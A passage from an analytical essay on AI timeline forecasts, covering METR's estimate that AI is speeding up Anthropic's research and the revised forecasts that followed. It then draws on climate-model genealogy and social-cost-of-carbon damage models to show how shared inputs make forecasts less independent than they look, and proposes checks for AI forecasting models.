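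METR's figure may also be wrong. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' AIs are included. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, 1.4 implies a speed-up of only 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range. METR suggests that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its AIs are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

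The choice of starting date matters too. In the spring, Anthropic calculated that its trend had steepened 1.9-fold if the change began with Opus 4.5 and 4.3-fold if it began with Opus 4.6.

Other evidence supports an acceleration, but the cause is less clear. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR thinks causes other than AI's own research probably contributed in late 2025, but it was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. METR's evidence that AI's own research now explains the change is hard for outsiders to weigh, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

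Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, offers a cross-check by estimating how much effective labour must grow to double the overall pace of progress. Training computation also contributes to progress, so algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and computation matter equally for finding better algorithms, effective labour must grow by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. She raised this to about 10 because easy improvements run out sooner, and noted that it closely matched the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff reported.

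That match depends on labour having an equal share. Kwa puts labour's share between 0.12 and 0.35. Even at 0.35, improving algorithms 2.5 times as fast takes about 14 times the labour, and at 0.12 it takes about 2,000 times. Both of Cotra's figures also come from Anthropic. She thanks Greenblatt for help with the modelling and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments.

The forecasters probably did share an error by underestimating how soon AI would speed up research, though 1.7 may overstate the size of that error. A value of 1.3 would mean the earlier forecasts were somewhat low, while 1.7 would suggest that something in the model is wrong. The AI Futures Project looked for the cause in its parameters and equations but reached no firm conclusion.

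### The revised forecasts

By 10 November all the project's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They define this roughly as the point when a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The team considered many kinds of evidence but named METR's report the biggest single influence. It also presented six calculations.

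| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | What it relies on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simplified AI Futures Model | July or September 2027 | the recent, faster pace of progress |
| Labour uplift | mid-2028 | self-reported uplift |
| Automation levels | late 2027 | Anthropic's chart of how far AI has automated research tasks |
| Uplift per index point | July or December 2027 | self-reported uplift, or an assumption that the speed-up began within the past year |
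| Davidson's toy model | some time in 2027 | an assumption that software gains can sustain themselves |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 | METR's estimate, as a speed-up of 1.7 |

Five of the six dates fall in 2027, but much of the evidence behind them comes from one company, whose staff answered surveys and whose internal data METR analysed. The agreement is therefore weaker support than five independent confirmations would be. The methods do use different equations, and the labour and automation trends would still hold if METR's estimate turned out to be wrong.

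The earliest date comes from the method that relies most on METR. The team ran the existing AI Futures Model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of runs had reached that speed-up by then. In those runs, AI tends to have good research judgement already, so progress continues to accelerate quickly. If Anthropic's progress sped up for a reason the model leaves out, the filter selects runs that match the speed-up but have a different cause for it. When the team also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast moved later, because many of the runs it had kept were accelerating faster than those two values allow.

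## How climate science and carbon-cost modelling handle shared inputs

Climate scientists have the same problem with a much larger set of models. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), research centres around the world run the same experiments on their own models and publish the results. Katzenberger, Perez-Carrasquilla and colleagues (2025), in *Developing Guidelines for Working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, count more than 84 models from at least 43 institutes. Many share code, and researchers have measured how much this reduces the number of independent models. Economists who estimate the cost of carbon emissions use far fewer models, and some modellers calibrated theirs on one another's results.

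### Counting independent climate models

Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, built a family tree of climate models from their output alone. They used control simulations, in which modellers hold outside influences such as greenhouse gases constant, and grouped models by how similarly their temperature or rainfall varied across space and time. The tree recovered many known relationships between models that came from the same institution, shared an atmospheric component, or were successive versions of one model. A follow-up, *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, found that most models in the next generation were closely tied to their predecessors.

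A family tree shows which models are related but not how many independent ones there are. Pennell and Reichler (*On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, 2010) estimated how many there were among 24 models. They mapped each model's errors by comparing its average climate for 1979 to 1999 with observations of 35 quantities, such as rainfall, wind and sea temperature. For most quantities, the average correlation between two models' error maps was between 0.2 and 0.6. They then removed the error pattern common to all 24 models to see whether the models still resembled one another.

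One of their two methods uses the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between models, which describe how the errors divide into separate patterns:

effective number = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

If the errors are unrelated, all the eigenvalues (λ) are equal and the result is n. If the errors are identical, only one eigenvalue differs from zero and the result is 1. For the 24 models, this method gave about 7.5, and the other method, which uses correlations between distant points on the maps, gave about 9. When Pennell and Reichler left the common error in, the eigenvalue method gave only 3 to 4.

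The lower figure is more relevant to someone who averages the models, because averaging doesn't remove a common error, but even 3 to 4 is probably too high. If every pair of models has the same correlation ρ, the eigenvalue formula simplifies to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²), while the formula for averaging forecasts has ρ in place of ρ². With 24 models and a correlation of 0.5, the first gives 3.6 and the second 1.9. Effective numbers from climate science and AI forecasting can therefore be compared directly only if they use the same definition.

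Pennell and Reichler also tested the effect of dropping closely related models. Nine pairs of models had significantly correlated errors even after they removed the error pattern common to all the models, and in each pair the two models came from the same centre or shared code. Removing six of these models raised the effective number of models among those that remained by less than 10%, so most of the overlap came from similarities across the whole set. If AI timeline models overlap in the same way, ignoring one of Epoch AI's two models would do little to make the rest independent.

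### Weighting models by independence

Researchers can also keep every model but give less weight to those that resemble others. Suppose two of three models are identical and the third is unrelated. Equal weighting gives the identical pair two thirds of the total weight, while weighting by independence gives the pair half, split equally between them, and the third model the other half.

*Qualitative Differences in Attempts to Account for Climate Model Dependence* (Abramowitz, 2018) reported that climate scientists had no agreed measure of model independence and rarely tried to correct for dependence. *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles* (Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson, 2026) reports that researchers now widely accept that weights should reflect both accuracy and independence. But *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) describes equal weighting as still the prevailing approach, despite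 growing evidence against it.

How models are weighted can affect the forecast. *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance* (2020) projected less future warming when models were weighted for accuracy and independence, though that result doesn't separate the two effects. Kuma (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, traced the models' shared code instead of comparing their output. Weighting models by their shared code partly reconciled two generations of models that had disagreed about how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles.

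Most weighting schemes treat similar output as a sign of dependence, but two models may give similar results because both are right. Similar output is an even less reliable sign of dependence for AI timelines. *GATE* and a re-run of Davidson's model reached the same date from very different training requirements, so a scheme based only on dates would treat them as near duplicates.

Grusdt and colleagues examine an alternative that weights models so that their average matches observations as closely as possible. A copy of an existing model can't improve the match, so they argue that this method needs no separate weights for independence. They also warn that it tends to understate uncertainty. When they started by assuming that every combination of weights for 38 invented models was equally likely, nearly all the weighted averages stayed close to the plain average, even though that assumption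 seems neutral.

*Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) checks model weights against observations that were not used to fit them. AI timeline forecasters can't yet check their predicted dates this way.

### How three carbon-cost models came to share sources

The social cost of carbon is the damage, in dollars, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. According to Howard and Sylvan (2016), a US government working group estimated it with three models: DICE, by William Nordhaus; FUND, by Richard Tol and David Anthoff; and PAGE, by Chris Hope. Each has a damage function, which converts a rise in temperature into a loss of economic output.

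*Damages Module*, a chapter of a 2017 US National Academies report, traced where these damage functions came from. The table lists the main links.

| Model version | Main sources for damages | Links to the other models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DICE 2010 | Two literature surveys, including one by Tol | Tol's survey includes results from earlier versions of these models |
| PAGE09 | A 2006 review of damage modelling and a 2006 coastal study | The review covers DICE, FUND and an earlier PAGE; the coastal study used FUND |
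| FUND 3.8 | Studies of separate sectors, many from the 1990s | Mostly outside studies and Tol's own work |

PAGE's builder had therefore calibrated the model partly on results from its earlier version. He also used Nordhaus's 1994 survey of experts on climate catastrophes, which Nordhaus had used for DICE. Diaz and Moore, in *Valuing Potential Climate Impacts* (2017), call this kind of calibration circular and question whether the working group should have weighted the three models equally when averaging them.

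The National Academies thought it appropriate for model builders to use the same literature, because a model that ignored good evidence would be worse. They called calibrating one model on another's output "more problematic". They also pointed out that if each model is unbiased, dependence between them leaves the average unbiased and only makes the uncertainty look smaller than it is. But a faulty shared source biases every model that uses it, as Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress did.

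The three models still disagreed widely. Damages at 4 °C of warming were about 4% of world output in DICE and PAGE but only about 1% in FUND, according to a page from another review by Diaz and Moore that Rising (2024) reproduces in *Current Understanding of Economic Consequences of Climate Change*. Much of the gap came from FUND's assumption that people become less vulnerable to climate change as they get richer. When Diaz and Moore gave all three models the same assumption, the spread at 4 °C fell to roughly a third of its original size.

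### Removing duplicates and updating the studies

A literature survey can count one estimate several times if later authors update or reuse it. Howard and Sterner (2017) found in *Few and Not So Far Between* that Nordhaus calibrated the 2013 version of DICE using a regression on 13 studies, of which five were his own and four came from the other two main modellers.

Howard and Sterner collected 43 suitable estimates of global damage. They counted an estimate as a duplicate if the same author had published a newer one with the same method, or if it relied on estimates already in the set. Removing duplicates left 26. They fitted damage to the square of the temperature rise. Their preferred version leaves out estimates for warming above 4 °C, which are highly speculative.

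| Warming up to 4 °C, catastrophes excluded | With duplicates | Without duplicates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of estimates | 38 | 21 |
| Loss of output at 3 °C | 3.0% | 5.4% |
| Central social cost of carbon in 2015 | $35 | $68 |
| Range from 5th to 95th percentile | $5 to $69 | $16 to $132 |

Removing duplicates nearly doubled the central cost estimate and widened the range. Older estimates tended to be lower, and authors had reused them more often, so the repetition had biased the average downward as well as making it look too certain.

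The size of the correction is debatable, though. When Howard and Sterner included the five estimates for higher temperatures, removing duplicates no longer made a statistically significant difference. They also had to decide how much an author must change an old estimate before it counts as new, and made exceptions for four studies.

Nordhaus and Moffat (2017), in *A Survey of Global Impacts of Climate Change*, tried to reproduce the estimates in Tol's surveys, and found many errors and some estimates they could not reproduce. According to Diaz and Moore, Nordhaus used the new survey for the 2016 version of DICE, in which 3 °C of warming reduces output by 2.1%. That is less than half of Howard and Sterner's figure, although both teams had carefully tried to clean up much the same literature.

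In *New science of climate change impacts on agriculture implies higher social cost*, Moore, Baldos and colleagues (2017) replaced the agricultural damage function in an existing model with one based on newer evidence. According to Life Itself's *Economic Impact of Climate Change*, the model was FUND, and updating this one sector doubled the model's estimate of the social cost of carbon.

The replacement also became a shared input. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022) took its agricultural damages from Moore and colleagues. According to *Extended crop yield meta-analysis data do not support upward SCC revision* (2025), the US Environmental Protection Agency used the same work in one of its models, where agriculture accounts for $103 of a $220 social cost of carbon. The crop data came from a single database published in 2014, whose original authors had reported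 results implying a moderate benefit from warming. Moore and colleagues found falling yields. The 2025 article disputes the higher cost, so nearly half of the $220 estimate depends on a contested reading of one dataset. Forecasters who replaced Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress with Epoch AI's are in a similar position.

### How far the comparison with AI forecasting holds

AI timeline models are more like carbon-cost models than climate models. In both fields, a few people built most of the models, some builders took values from others, and all the models extend limited evidence into conditions nobody has observed. Diaz and Moore note that DICE's damage function was calibrated at 2.5 °C of warming, so its results for 6 °C depend on the shape of the curve. Similarly, a timeline model's date can depend on how its builder extends a trend in time horizons.

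The comparison with climate models is much weaker. Scientists can check a climate model against measurements of dozens of quantities at thousands of places, which is why Pennell and Reichler could estimate correlations from only 24 models. There are only about half a dozen timeline models, and each gives one main date, which is too little data for such an estimate. Climate models also share well-established equations for the movement of air and water, whereas timeline models share uncertain judgements, such as how long an AI must work before it gets feedback.

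Forecasters could still compare the models' errors on quantities they can observe each year, such as spending on training, growth in computation or time horizons. If two models repeatedly missed in the same direction, that would be some evidence of a common error, but forecasters might learn little from it about the dates the models predict. Pennell and Reichler mention a similar limit for climate models, whose accuracy about the present may have little connection with their accuracy about trends.

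### Four checks for AI forecasting models

Most of the corrections used for carbon costs don't require known outcomes, so AI forecasters could adapt them. They could sensibly start with a table showing which sources each model uses, like the one the National Academies compiled. The example below covers Thomas Kwa's model and the six listed at the beginning. An empty cell means that no link is documented, though one may exist.

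| Model | Cotra's training requirement | Hernandez and Brown's image classifiers | Erdil and Besiroglu's vision study | METR's time horizons | Values from another timeline model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological anchors report | original | yes, rate halved | | | |
| Full Takeoff Model | yes, raised tenfold | yes, rate halved | | | Cotra's |
| Direct Approach | | | yes | | |
| *GATE* | yes | | yes | | Cotra's |
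| AI 2027 timeline model | | | | yes | |
| AI Futures Model | | | | yes | |
| Kwa's model | | | | | AI Futures Model and others |

The first four models form a chain because *GATE* shares a requirement with Cotra's and Davidson's models and a study of algorithms with the Direct Approach. The last three form a second chain, and nothing in these columns clearly connects it to the first. A column for Epoch AI's data and staff would connect them, because Epoch AI built two of the older models and the AI Futures Model now uses Epoch AI's index of AI ability. The number of separate groups therefore depends on which columns the table includes.

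Such a table can reveal copied values, common datasets and circular calibration, but not how much each source affects a forecast or any habits of thought that no one cites. A cited source may also not support the value a model uses. Diaz and Moore found that the damage from half a metre of sea-level rise is about $2 trillion a year in PAGE, but $1 billion to $2 billion a year in the study PAGE cites. Compilers should record the value each model uses as well as its source, and ask the model's builders about anything undocumented.

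Forecasters could find out which shared sources matter by re-running every model with one source replaced. The 2025 re-run of Davidson's model did this for growth rates, but only in that model. If a new figure for algorithmic progress moved five dates by six years and left two unchanged, readers would know which forecasts depended on the old figure. The test would not show whether either figure is correct. Using at least two replacements from different datasets would reduce the risk of creating another shared error.

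When someone replaces several sources, the order affects how much each replacement changes the result. In Howard and Sterner's analysis, removing duplicates raised the damage coefficient by 81% when it was the last correction, but by only about 50% when another correction followed. Forecasters should test each replacement alone and then in combination, as the 2025 re-run did.

Forecasters could use a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how uncertain the models' average is, which re-running the models with fixed values doesn't show. In each round, they would draw one value for each shared input, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, give it to every model that uses that input, and draw the private inputs separately. The carbon-cost working group took a step in this direction. Diaz and Moore report that it standardised the economic scenarios, the discount rate and the climate's sensitivity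 to carbon dioxide across its three models.

Suppose five models each have a typical error of 10 years, combining 8 years from one shared input and 6 years from private inputs. If each model draws the shared input separately, the average of the five appears to have a typical error of 4.5 years. With a single draw for all five, the error is 8.4 years, the same as for an average of 1.4 independent models.

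Builders would need to convert the draw into their own settings, such as Davidson's separate values for research effort and its effect on efficiency. The simulation measures how much stated uncertainty the models share. It can't detect an error in an equation, a true value outside the stated range, or a mistake in an input that a builder holds constant.

Several analysts who haven't seen a published value could estimate the same quantity themselves. An organiser would give them the underlying data, such as the computation and test scores of past AI systems, but not the published trend or the forecasts that use it. They would work separately and submit their estimates before discussing them. If the estimates clustered far from the published value, the likely cause would be a calculation error or a choice made in the original analysis. If they varied widely, the data would not support a single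 figure.

Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament don't meet this standard, because several teams started from Hernandez and Brown's result. Better candidates may be difficult to find, since many people who understand the data already know the well-known estimates. Statisticians from other fields could help, especially if the organiser removed the names of the AI systems. New analysts' estimates would still reflect any bias in the data, such as the omission of systems whose developers kept the details secret.
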